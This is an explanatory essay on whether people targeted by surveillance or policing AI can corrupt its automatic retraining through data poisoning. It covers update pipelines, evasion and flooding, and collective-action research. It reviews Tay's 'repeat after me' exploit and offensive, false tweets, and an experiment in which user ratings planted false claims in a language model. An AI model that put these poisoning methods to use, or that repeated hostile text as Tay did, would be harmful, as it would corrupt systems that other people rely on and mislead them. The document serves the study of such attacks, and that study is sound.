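# Poisoning self-updating AI systems: can the people a system targets corrupt its retraining?

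## What self-updating systems are and how poisoning them works

Most AI systems contain a model, a set of numbers that a training process has fitted to examples so that the model can take in something new (a photograph, a message, a record of where a phone has been) and return a prediction. In the simplest arrangement, a team gathers examples, trains the model, tests it and deploys it, and the numbers stay fixed until somebody decides to retrain it. In a self-updating system, an automated process keeps collecting new data after deployment, training the model on them and putting the updated model into service.

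People who supply a model's training data have some influence over what the model becomes. Data poisoning is the deliberate use of that influence to make the model behave wrongly. Computer-security researchers have studied it for about twenty years, mostly with spammers and virus writers as the attackers. The roles are different when the system is coercive, meaning that a state, agency or company (the operator) uses it to watch, select, censor, punish or use force against people (the targets). If such a system retrains on its targets' behaviour, they supply part of its training data, and those who deliberately oppose the system (the resisters) could try to corrupt it through that data. Whether they could succeed, and whether a lack of human checks on the retraining would help them, depends first on how the retraining works.

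### The update loop

Suppose a transit police force installs cameras in a large railway station, with software that flags "unusual" movement. The system is invented, but its parts are ordinary. For every passer-by, the cameras record a track of the person's speed, path, and where and how long they stopped. A filter removes broken records and may also remove suspicious ones, which engineers call sanitisation. Each remaining track then needs a label, which is the answer attached to a training example, in this case "usual" or "unusual". A guard may supply the label after stopping somebody, or the software may reuse its own earlier classification. Training adjusts the model to fit the labelled tracks, and a test then measures how well the new model performs on tracks not used in training. If the result is good enough, the new model replaces the old one, and the guards use its alarms to decide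 whom to stop next.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes loops like this at Meta. The pipeline logs a model's predictions together with the inputs. Every several hours or days, a job retrains the model on the latest data, holding back a small set to test it. Because the held-back set comes from the same batch as the training data, a bug that corrupts one usually corrupts the other, and the bad model passes. Engineers also tend to take longer to find and fix the bug than the pipeline takes to retrain the model. These bugs were accidental, but a test set drawn from deliberately poisoned data would have the same weakness.

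A person can take part in any of these steps by looking through samples of the incoming data, attaching labels, reading the test results or approving the switch. In practice, people seem to be involved mostly near the end. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models in production. Most of the technical steps ran automatically, but the engineers read the validation figures themselves and supervised the promotion of a new model. *MLOps* (2023) describes a more automated pipeline, in which a trigger starts the retraining and an automatic check on the data determines whether the pipeline releases a new version or halts.

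Retraining is unreviewed when no person inspects the new data or approves the new model before it goes into use. Filters and tests written by people still run. People may also still handle the model's outputs, which is easy to mistake for reviewing the retraining. Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommends people in Gaza as targets, had analysts to verify its recommendations. According to investigative reports cited by Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, the analysts spent only 20 seconds on each case, checking whether the person was male. Even a careful analyst would be checking a single output and would learn little about the model's training data. Similarly, the station guard who stops a passenger and records "harmless" supplies a label without ever seeing the training set.

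### Archives, streams and forgetting

An operator who retrains from time to time works from a fixed archive. Staff can search it, remove records and retrain from scratch. For many methods, the order of the examples makes no difference, because the goal is to find the model that best fits the whole archive.

Online learning drops the archive. The model changes after each new example or small batch, and the example can then go. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study a standard version of the rule:

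$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla \Omega(w_t)\right)$$

$w_t$ stands for the model's numbers at step $t$, and $(x_t, y_t)$ for the newest example and its label. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on that example, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing too large. The gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction in which these two quantities rise, so the rule takes a step the other way, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of that step. Since every model starts from the one before it, a single altered example affects all the models that follow, and its effect depends on when it arrives. A poisoner who can alter only a limited number of examples can therefore choose when to alter them, a choice that doesn't exist in archive training. Many systems, including Meta's, fall between the two arrangements and retrain in batches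 on recent data.

Self-updating systems favour recent data because the relation between inputs and right answers can change over time, which specialists call concept drift. In the station, for example, winter coats slow people down, a platform closes, or a strike leaves crowds standing where nobody stood before. Data from before such a change can become useless or even harmful to the model, which is why *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) treats a forgetting mechanism as crucial. According to *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018), there are two main forgetting mechanisms. Engineers can keep a sliding window of only the most recent examples, or they can keep older examples and give them less weight.

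A model that has lost a pattern must learn it again when the pattern returns, as *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) points out. A station detector with a short memory would therefore have to relearn the Christmas rush every year. Sliding windows can also require repeated training from scratch, which Woźniak and Klonowski (2026), in *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, try to avoid by subtracting the influence of old examples from the existing model. An operator can lengthen the memory, but the detector will then lag behind changes in people's behaviour.

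A longer memory dilutes a poisoner's data but keeps it for longer. Suppose resisters produce one track in ten for one week. Their poisoning share, the fraction of the training data that they control, is about 2.3 per cent in a 30-day window and about 0.06 per cent in a three-year archive. But a month after they stop, the window contains none of their tracks, while the archive still has them all.

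The literature does not show that faster forgetting always makes a system easier to poison. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) wrote only that online learning "potentially simplifies" attacks through training data, since an adversary can shape how the model changes. They added that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the online learners harmed most by poisoning were those whose learning rates fell quickly, so that they soon stopped adapting. A likely reason is that early examples produce the largest updates, which honest data arriving later can barely correct.

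### Poisoning, evasion and flooding

The station detector can fail its operator in ways that don't involve its training data, and discussions of resistance often conflate these failures with those that do. To separate them, we can assume the detector is of the kind that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. It computes the average of all the tracks in its training set, draws a boundary at a fixed distance around that average, and classes any track outside the boundary as unusual. When it retrains, it adds only tracks that it has already classed as usual, as a precaution against people feeding it arbitrary data. Barreno and colleagues chose this design because it allows exact analysis and did not present it as the state of the art.

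Evasion means fooling a trained model with an unusual input, such as wearing a mask in front of a face-recognition camera. In the station, someone with a reason to linger might keep moving at a commuter's pace instead. This doesn't change the model, so the next person who lingers still sets off the alarm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also distinguishes the two attacks by timing, with poisoning happening during training and evasion happening once the trained model is in use (NIST, 2025).

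Flooding attacks the capacity to respond. If a few hundred people set off the alarm in one afternoon, the guards do not have time to answer every alarm, even if all of them are correct. The same would happen if the alarms came by telephone and there were no AI in the building. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an email example in which a spammer forges a victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. The paper classes this among the attacks that do not affect training.

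Poisoning the detector would take longer. Over some weeks, many people halt near the east stairs for slightly longer than commuters normally do, but never long enough to cross the boundary. The detector classes their tracks as usual and trains on them. The average shifts towards longer halts, and the boundary shifts with it because it sits at a fixed distance from the average. Somewhat longer halts now fall inside the boundary, enter the next training set and move the boundary again. Eventually, a halt that would once have brought a guard goes unnoticed for everybody, including people who took no part in the poisoning. Training only on "usual" tracks does not prevent this, because the detector classes the poisoned tracks as usual.

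Retraining blurs these distinctions. A successful evasion leaves a record that the software has classed as usual, and that record enters the next training set even if nobody intended it to. Flooding doesn't affect this detector's retraining, because flagged tracks never enter its training data. It would if hurried guards supplied the labels instead and marked everything "false alarm". A finished model that nobody retrains is vulnerable only to evasion and flooding.

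### Two aims

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence, meaning whether the attacker alters the training (a "causative" attack) or exploits the model as it stands (an "exploratory" attack). The second is the kind of failure the attacker wants, and the third is how specific that failure should be, from a single chosen case to a broad class of cases. Two combinations matter most for poisoners.

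A poisoner may want to make the whole system useless, which is called an indiscriminate availability attack. The 2006 paper defines an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both missed cases and false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable; the 2010 version emphasizes false alarms. In the email example, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, and it starts to block normal mail. A station detector poisoned in the same way would flag hundreds of commuters. Such an attack is hard to overlook, and Barreno and colleagues note that it may be used to force an administrator to switch the system off, which is presumably what many resisters would want.

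The other aim is to create a blind spot, which the classification calls a targeted attack on integrity. The system keeps working but no longer catches one kind of case. For example, a spammer planning a campaign first sends harmless messages that use the campaign's words in a different order. The filter retrains on them and later lets the campaign through. Barreno and colleagues observe that the main difficulty is getting the filter to retrain on these messages before the campaign begins. A regular, automatic retraining schedule would therefore help the attacker. The shifted boundary at the east stairs is a blind spot of this kind. Overall accuracy might hardly change, so an operator who looked only at that figure would have no reason to worry.

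Some attacks fit neither description neatly. Suppose resisters wanted the detector to flag one official every time he walked through the station. Barreno and colleagues would count that as a targeted availability attack, by analogy with the merchant in their 2010 paper who wants a competitor's customers blocked. NIST uses "integrity violation" more broadly, for any interference that makes a model produce the predictions the attacker wants, and would probably classify the same attack that way.

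Both Barreno papers assume a strong attacker. In the 2006 analysis, the adversary knows the algorithm, the measurements it uses and its current state, and supplies every new data point. The 2010 paper assumes the attacker knows the training algorithm, and deliberately overestimates the attacker. That is sound practice for building a defence, but it makes the results a poor guide to what passengers in a station could do. They would know little about the software, and thousands of ordinary travellers would be supplying data alongside them. They would also control only how they move. NIST treats control over labels as a separate capability that an attacker may lack, and passengers lack it where guards write the labels. Where the software reuses its own verdicts as labels, a passenger who stays inside the boundary is automatically labelled "usual".

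### What is publicly known about coercive systems

It is hard to tell how closely any real coercive system resembles the invented one. The most useful public comparison is by Sania, Ziosi and Barez, who traced six systems from first idea to current state: Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam called SlimmeCheck, Lavender, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-recognition payment system. They drew on audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, testimony and press investigations. They found the largest gaps in public information about design, development and testing. Information about the model and its training data is limited or incomplete for every system except SlimmeCheck, and only SlimmeCheck and the British vans have been evaluated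 in much detail on the public record.

Sania and colleagues do not discuss retraining in the main text of their paper, and they document no system that retrains without human review. They report that the platform in Xinjiang gathers data with advanced computer vision but that, according to investigative reports, simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions decide whom the police detain. Fixed rules have no training set to poison, so resisters could at most mislead the cameras and databases that feed them, or poison the image-recognition models behind those cameras if somebody retrains them.

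None of this shows that coercive AI is never retrained without review. There are only six cases, and Sania and colleagues chose them partly because enough had been published about them in English. They include no camera system sold as self-learning and none of the commercial crime-prediction products that US police departments have bought. Operators also have good reason to keep their retraining schedules secret. For now, evidence about poisoning such systems has to come by analogy from spam filters, recommendation pipelines, chatbots and laboratory models. The analogy is closest for the mechanics of training, which are much the same whoever runs the system. It is weaker for the people involved, because resisters risk arrest if they fail, whereas spammers lose only a mailing.

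## Three views on whether retraining helps the people a system targets

Retraining lets people change a model, but it also lets the operator repair it. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Some argue that a system that learns from people depends on them, so they can steer or spoil it. Others argue that the operator keeps the advantage because it chooses the data and acts last. Several scholars of authoritarian politics argue instead that repression spoils the operator's data even if nobody tries to sabotage it. These writers seldom reply to one another, and few of them had a self-updating police or censorship system in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to one.

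### A system that learns from people depends on them

Search engines, recommendation systems and image classifiers depend on data that the public produces by clicking, rating and posting. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) define data leverage as the power this dependence gives the public. People can exert it by withholding or deleting their data (a "data strike"), contributing harmful data, or taking their data to a competitor.

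A small data strike achieves little because each additional example improves a model less than the one before, so a company with billions of users loses little when a few thousand stop contributing. Poisoning can do more with fewer people, because false examples push the model toward wrong predictions, while missing ones only make it slightly less accurate. Vincent and colleagues therefore judge that a small group of poisoners can have very large effects.

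*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the poisoners would have to work together, because one person's record has almost no effect among millions. If a small fraction of users all make the same change to their data, they can teach the model an association of their choosing, provided that the pattern they plant is rare in everybody else's data. They can also try to make the model ignore something it would otherwise use, such as a private attribute.

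Neither paper relies on the operator's goodwill, and Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) designed their proposal in *POTs* for operators who lack it. They observe that most research on fair algorithms relies on the company that runs a system to fix it, which doesn't work when the company gains from the harm. They propose "protective optimization technologies", tools that let the affected people change what a system takes in from the world. These people know more about the harm than the operator does because they experience it directly.

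The same premises can also support the view that retraining helps the people a coercive operator targets. The operator's system has to keep learning from these people, so they decide part of what it learns. A coordinated minority can change a model, so the targets can change this one without anybody's permission, and each automatic retraining gives them another opportunity. They face one fewer obstacle if nobody reviews the retraining.

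Vincent and colleagues write about technology companies, and their theory is partly about bargaining. The public damages a product until the company changes its conduct, and a group might even poison some data and then offer the "antidote" in exchange for a concession. This part of the theory fits a secret police force less well, because the force has no customers to lose and its targets can't take their data to a rival. Vincent and colleagues also note that whether people see poisoning as political dissidence or as sabotage depends on the society.

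Hardt and colleagues also write about commercial platforms, but harsher ones. Their main example is gig work, where platforms use algorithms to "profile, control, and discipline workers". They still call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the workers are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. Later work has kept to this setting. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) allows several groups to act on the same system at once, but the system still belongs to a firm and the groups are still its users.

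Only Kulynych and colleagues discuss coercion at any length. They use predictive policing and face-recognition surveillance as examples of harms that a fairer algorithm would leave in place, because a surveillance system that works equally well on every skin colour still watches everybody. However, the countermeasures they list against face recognition are printed glasses, camouflage and a patterned scarf, which are all forms of evasion rather than poisoning. Their worked example of poisoning involves a bank's credit-scoring model. Volunteers take out loans and repay them, and the model, retrained on the new records, wrongly rejects fewer applicants with little money. The example shows people steering a self-updating system from outside, but it assumes that the volunteers can see the bank's training data, which the targets of a police system almost certainly could not.

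### The operator chooses the data and moves last

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that people can't protect themselves by altering the photographs they post. Tools such as Fawkes make almost invisible changes to a picture before its owner uploads it. These changes are meant to stop a face-recognition model trained on the altered pictures from recognising the same person in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera. Companies that collect posted pictures to train these models make their systems available to police forces, so the setting involves coercion.

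The objection is that the company acts after the picture's owner. Once a company has copied a picture from the web, the owner can no longer alter that copy, but the company can still choose how to train on it, and can choose again next year. The alteration therefore has to work against every model later trained on the picture, while the company needs only one method that overcomes it. The company could obtain the tool, alter some pictures of its own and train a model to withstand the changes. It could also wait for researchers to publish a better model, without knowing that anyone had altered any pictures. If a new version of the tool works against the new model too, the company can ignore recent pictures and train on the older ones.

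The company can also study any protective tool offered to the general public, but it keeps its own model secret, so users never learn whether their pictures fooled it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race, because improving a tool does not protect pictures the company already has. Their experiments on two such tools support this. They put their hope in legislation, and they warn that people who trust the tools may post pictures they otherwise wouldn't.

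*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes an "imbalance of capabilities that favors regimes over dissidents" and attributes it mainly to money. Advanced surveillance is expensive and needs central coordination, and governments can supply both the money and the coordination. A few firms control the advanced chips and the strongest models, and activists who rely on a closed model must send their data to someone else's servers.

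On this view, retraining is how the operator recovers. Resisters may succeed at first, but the operator can then change what it collects, what it trains on and how it trains, and it has more staff and computing power than they will ever have.

The argument is very strong for faces and weaker for most other things. It depends on old data remaining useful, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30, but data on movements through a railway station goes out of date much sooner. An operator that drops recent data to avoid the poison therefore also loses information about how people behave now. The operator must also have kept the old data, which an online learner may have discarded.

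A further difficulty is that the power to move last helps only if somebody uses it to make a choice, and nobody does so where retraining goes unreviewed. Waiting for a better model takes little effort, but a person still has to decide to adopt it. A process that trains on each day's new data will keep doing so after the data have gone bad, however rich its owner is.

Even if the operator defeated poisoning completely, people could still try to evade the system. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that evasion reverses the order of moves, because the operator commits to a model first and people then adapt their appearance to it.

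### Repression spoils its own data

In 2018, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that machine learning might turn the concentration of information, a great handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, into a decisive advantage. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in "Spirals of Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), which Farrell (2023) summarizes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. They argue that authoritarian governments find it hard to produce good data because officials falsify any figure on which their careers depend. Machine learning doesn't remove that incentive, and it can make the data worse, because a biased model can produce decisions that generate more biased data. A regime that punishes open criticism has few ways of detecting this.

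The population also distorts the record. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, calls the result the authoritarian data problem. People who fear punishment leave things unsaid, censors delete much of what others write, and paid or automated accounts fill the gap with propaganda that is hard to tell from genuine opinion. Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local authorities may suppress alerts when the leadership asks for stability and inflate them when it asks for vigilance. Firms that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate its reliability.

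So a repressive government trains its models on what frightened people are willing to reveal and ambitious officials are willing to report. The models will be least reliable at predicting what people would do if they stopped being afraid, which is what most concerns the government. If that is right, deliberate sabotage adds little to the distortion that fear has already caused.

That last step goes beyond what Yang and Farrell wrote, since neither compares the effects of fear with those of sabotage, but there are good reasons to take it. Fear acts on millions of people at once, without organisers. It is hard to prosecute somebody for a message they never sent. An automatic filter that deletes suspicious records cannot restore missing ones.

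There are also good reasons to be cautious about this argument. Self-censorship leaves gaps in the data wherever people are afraid, but those gaps may not help a particular group of resisters. If they want cameras to stop flagging people who wait at a certain staircase, other residents' caution online doesn't help them. The argument also applies much better to systems that monitor opinions than to those that track faces or phones, because people can keep their opinions to themselves but still have to show their faces and carry their phones when they go to work. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known individuals in controlled settings. They see the problem in attempts to pick out unknown "risky" people from a whole population. The evidence is also thin. Farrell describes the 2022 article's arguments as plausibility claims, and the quantitative support he cites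 is Yang's own test of a Chinese censorship model.

### Where the arguments fit together

These views are mostly compatible. Vincent and colleagues concede that if a company detects poisoned data and deletes them, the poisoning becomes a data strike. A small strike hardly affects a company with plenty of data. But self-censorship under a dictatorship already resembles an enormous data strike, although nobody organized it and it makes no demands. An operator that removes the poison is therefore left with the impoverished data that Yang describes.

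The operator can use its resources to make up for part of that loss. Yang points out that censors could train their models on posts from countries without internet censorship, where people write what the censors' own citizens have learned to avoid. A state that can collect such posts depends less on the people it targets for training data. Farrell notes that the foreign posts are an imperfect substitute, because people abroad don't talk about quite the same things.

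The views seem to conflict most sharply over whom time favors. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that it favors the operator, because models improve while old pictures stay the same. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the state to have an advantage at first, which shrinks as citizens learn how the systems work. Both can be right because they consider different kinds of data. A face takes decades to change much, while slang, meeting places and travel habits can change in weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how these faster changes push a regime to keep retraining and recalibrating its systems. But to follow new slang, the regime has to train on messages from the people who invented it, which gives those people the influence over the model that Vincent and colleagues describe.

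Whether retraining helps resisters also depends on their aims. A company that repairs its face-recognition model after a year defeats someone who wanted lasting privacy, but the repair comes too late to stop someone who needed the cameras to fail on the day of a demonstration.

### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements come down to six questions, most of which are open to evidence.

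1. How much of the data must resisters corrupt? Hardt and colleagues expect a very small fraction to be enough. But the fraction depends on everything else in the training set, and the operator decides what else goes in.

2. Who controls the data and the labels? The volunteers in the bank example control both, because they choose to borrow and their repayment is the label. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot change a label, and that a group limited to changing its own features needs more members. In a coercive system, the labels may come from guards, censors or officials with figures to protect.

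3. Does the damage last? Radiya-Dixit and colleagues assume that the operator holds old data that still describe the present. If it has discarded them, or if behaviour has moved on, there may be nothing sound to retrain on.

4. Can enough people act together? Vincent and colleagues take heart from boycotts that spread by hashtag without central leadership. Against this, *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding, in which people leave the effort to others, among the known obstacles to collective action on algorithms. Groups can also get in each other's way: in the model that Battiloro and colleagues propose, one group's data can weaken the pattern that another is trying to plant. Repression adds informers and prison. Self-censorship needs no coordination at all.

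5. Do automated checks suffice when no person is looking? Vincent and colleagues foresee a constant arms race between poisoners and data scientists. An operator might also gain some protection without searching for poison. Battiloro and colleagues cite a finding that differentially private training, which limits how far any one record can affect a model, can impede collective action. Neither kind of protection would reveal what frightened people have left out.

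6. What does a corrupted system do? Someone who lies on a dating site makes the recommendations worse for other users, as Vincent and colleagues observe. Kulynych and colleagues admit that when a town alters its roads to keep a navigation app's traffic out, the cars probably go through somewhere else. A corrupted police system might overlook the people it was built to catch, or it might send officers after people who had done nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even an uncorrupted system has to trade one of these errors against the other.

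## Chatbots changed by their users, from Tay to models trained on feedback

Tay is the best-known case of the public corrupting an AI system. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was saying that Hitler had been right. The surviving evidence suggests that many of the worst tweets involved no learning, although much of the press said Tay had learned from abusive users, which would make it a case of data poisoning. Later systems provide better evidence. In 2025, researchers changed some of a language model's answers using only the controls available to an ordinary user, and in 2026 the software company Cursor described retraining a coding assistant on its users' behaviour every few hours.

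### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on the morning of 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American for an audience aged 18 to 24, and Microsoft described it as research on conversational understanding. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay's language ability came from anonymised public data and material written by professional comedians. Microsoft said its team had cleaned and filtered the public data.

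Tay was also supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported at launch that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and a developer told BuzzFeed much the same, as Walker (2016) noted in *Reason*. These statements don't make clear whether the software kept notes on each user, which would affect only its conversations with that user, or retrained the model that everybody shared.

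The most detailed timeline comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), he reconstructed events from tweets and from posts on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoyed trolling mainstream public figures. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, people provoked the bot more or less at random, without any sign of knowing how it worked. At about 16:50, one user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on the board. Users could then make Tay publish whatever they liked, and they shared screenshots of the results.

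Microsoft began deleting Tay's tweets and suspended the account about 16 hours after launch, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times. The company's explanation changed over the next two days. It first described the problem as a side effect of learning, in a statement quoted by Fortune: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then told the trade magazine eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

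On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft did not publicly explain how the vulnerability worked. On 30 March, it accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The bot got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that somebody was too fast and should rest, and Microsoft withdrew it again.

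### How much of Tay's output was learned

Poisoning Tay would mean that users' messages changed the model, or a store of text it drew on, so that it later told other people things it would not otherwise have said. Most of the ways Tay could have produced an offensive tweet are not poisoning. If it repeated a user's text, the model stayed the same. If it composed the tweet from its original training data, the fault lay in data Microsoft chose before the launch.

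Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated what users had typed. A Zeus News writer who searched through Tay's tweets reached this conclusion, but found that some of the stranger ones were not copies. Thomas quotes similar judgements from the Guardian, which thought Tay had only been repeating users in most cases, and Business Insider, which wrote that people had used the repetition trick in "some — but not all" instances. These are all impressions. An outsider would struggle to count the copied tweets, because Microsoft deleted tweets and screenshots often leave out the request that prompted them.

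Thomas changed his mind about this within a day. He first wrote that the repeated text entered Tay's language system, so its words came up again in later conversations, which would have been poisoning. He then looked for examples and found none. As far as he could tell, Tay produced the text only directly after the command. A phrase that one user supplied and Tay later used with another would be good evidence of learning, but Thomas was working from screenshots and cached pages, so his failure to find such a phrase is weak evidence that there were none.

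In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced the command to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that answers according to hand-written rules. Collections of these rules included "repeat after me", and Thomas inferred that Microsoft had reused some of them and forgotten to remove this one. Davi Ottenheimer, who noticed the trick before Thomas, makes the same argument in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, and in the subtitle he calls the bot "backdoored, not turned". On their account, the trolls used a leftover command, and the learning system had little to do with the result.

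This is plausible, but both men were outsiders. Thomas says he had no access to Tay's code, and Ottenheimer is defending a diagnosis he made at the time. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine with no AI in it but offered no proof.

The replies that did not just repeat users' words are harder to interpret. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Another reply linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. Thomas thinks the Gervais reply looks like ordinary output from software that assembles sentences from a large body of text. The internet contained Holocaust denial and careless comparisons with Hitler long before Tay went online, so neither reply shows that the trolls had taught it anything. Tay may still have learned from the trolls, who had been writing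 to it for much of the day.

Fixed rules also governed some of Tay's behaviour. It gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, and it reliably rejected Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in video gaming. Users' messages would not have changed such rules, no matter how the rest of the system learned.

It is unknown whether Microsoft's software retrained anything during those 16 hours and, if so, which messages it used and how it filtered them. The phrase "as it learns" suggests some retraining, but it comes from a hurried press statement and would also fit a bot that only stored notes on each user. Tay is therefore a documented case of people abusing a chatbot, but it may not be a case of data poisoning.

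A much smaller bot fits the popular story better. Thomas quotes a developer on Hacker News whose chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after it went live. The developer read the logs and traced the remarks to one particularly vitriolic user, then left the bot running without a reset to see whether it would recover. After a few months of talking with other people, the bot made such remarks much less often, but it had not stopped. The anecdote is anonymous, but the developer had the bot's logs, and nobody outside Microsoft had the logs for Tay.

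### Xiaoice, and how far trolls resemble resisters

When Microsoft launched Tay, it already ran a similar chatbot in China called Xiaoice, released in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts how Xiaoice gained a reputation as the "nicer" of the two. Millions of young people exchanged messages with it, often after heartbreak or the loss of a job. Fortune put its audience on the social network Weibo at 15 million, and Xiaoice had apparently had no major incident before Tay's launch.

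Xiaoice talked to millions of people without being corrupted as Tay was. Its better record is hard to explain because the two bots differed in language, country, users and time in service. People who want comfort from a chatbot have little reason to sabotage it. Chinese censorship may also have helped, since platforms and users there already kept much inflammatory political text out of sight, but that is conjecture. It is also unclear how much Xiaoice learned from its users.

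Tay's attackers are a poor model for people resisting a coercive system. Tay had no power over them, and they probably risked nothing worse than losing a Twitter account. They could also see at once whether a trick worked, which is how the "repeat after me" command spread from one person to a whole message board in five minutes. People trying to shift the boundary of the station detector described earlier would have to keep at it for weeks, and then someone would have to risk being stopped by a guard to find out whether they had succeeded.

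Microsoft wanted the public to like Tay, so public embarrassment was enough to make it switch the bot off. A secret police force, by contrast, might not be embarrassed if its software began to flag the wrong people, and the public might never find out.

The trolls forced Microsoft to turn Tay off, an outcome that resisters might want for other systems. Barreno and colleagues describe forcing a shutdown as one possible purpose of an attack that fills a system with errors. Tay's attackers may have forced the shutdown without corrupting any training data. But Tay was an experiment, and little depended on it. A metro that takes fares by face recognition, or an army that picks targets with software, would find it much harder to do without its system while engineers looked for the fault.

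### How ratings can change a model's answers

Many current chatbots learn from their users in a more orderly way. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company periodically trains the model on these ratings. Developers have had several reasons to think this is safe. The ratings of many users should outweigh those of a few malicious ones. Earlier research had found that this kind of training mostly changes a model's tone and style rather than its knowledge. Users also cannot write the answers they rate.

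Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested these assumptions with an attacker who controls only the prompts and the ratings. To see how such an attacker could change a model's factual claims, it helps to look at what a rating does in training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and then draws one. Hilel and colleagues trained their model with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which adjusts those probabilities by reducing the following loss, averaged over all the rated answers:

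$$\text{loss}=1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z)\big),\qquad r=\log p_{\text{new}}-\log p_{\text{old}}$$

The rating $f$ is $1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. The model in training gives the rated answer probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and a fixed earlier copy gives it probability $p_{\text{old}}$, so $r$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The term $z$ measures how far the model has drifted from the earlier copy on that prompt, and $\beta$ controls the balance between following the ratings and staying close to the copy. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To reduce the loss, training makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely.

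This formula has no term for truth, so if a user approves a false statement, training makes that statement more likely, by the same process that makes a politer tone more likely when users approve of it.

The attacker still has to get the model to produce the false statement before approving it. Hilel and colleagues wrote prompts to which the model was likely to give either a false answer or a harmless one, and the attacker then rated whichever came out. This uncertainty matters because training can't raise a probability much if it is already close to 1. If the earlier copy gives the false answer half the time, $r$ can rise to $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it gives the false answer 99 per cent of the time, $r$ can rise only to about 0.01, so a thumbs-up barely changes the model.

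The change also has to spread from the attacker's contrived prompt to the questions other people ask. It can because the model computes all its answers with the same set of numbers, so adjusting them for one prompt also affects its answers to similar prompts.

### Results with and without access to the training data

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The team invented two animals and tried to make the model treat them as real. They trained it on 2,000 rated examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public set of ratings that Zephyr had already been trained on, so that they would change the model as little as possible.

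In the first experiment, the attacker had privileged access and could write false answers directly into the training data. Afterwards, the model preferred the planted claim to a truthful alternative in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Hilel and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound on the effect of poisoned ratings.

In a second experiment, the attacker no longer had this access and could only write prompts and rate the results. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51 per cent, or in 65 per cent if the attacker's prompts also contained the question a later user would ask. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed in either experiment.

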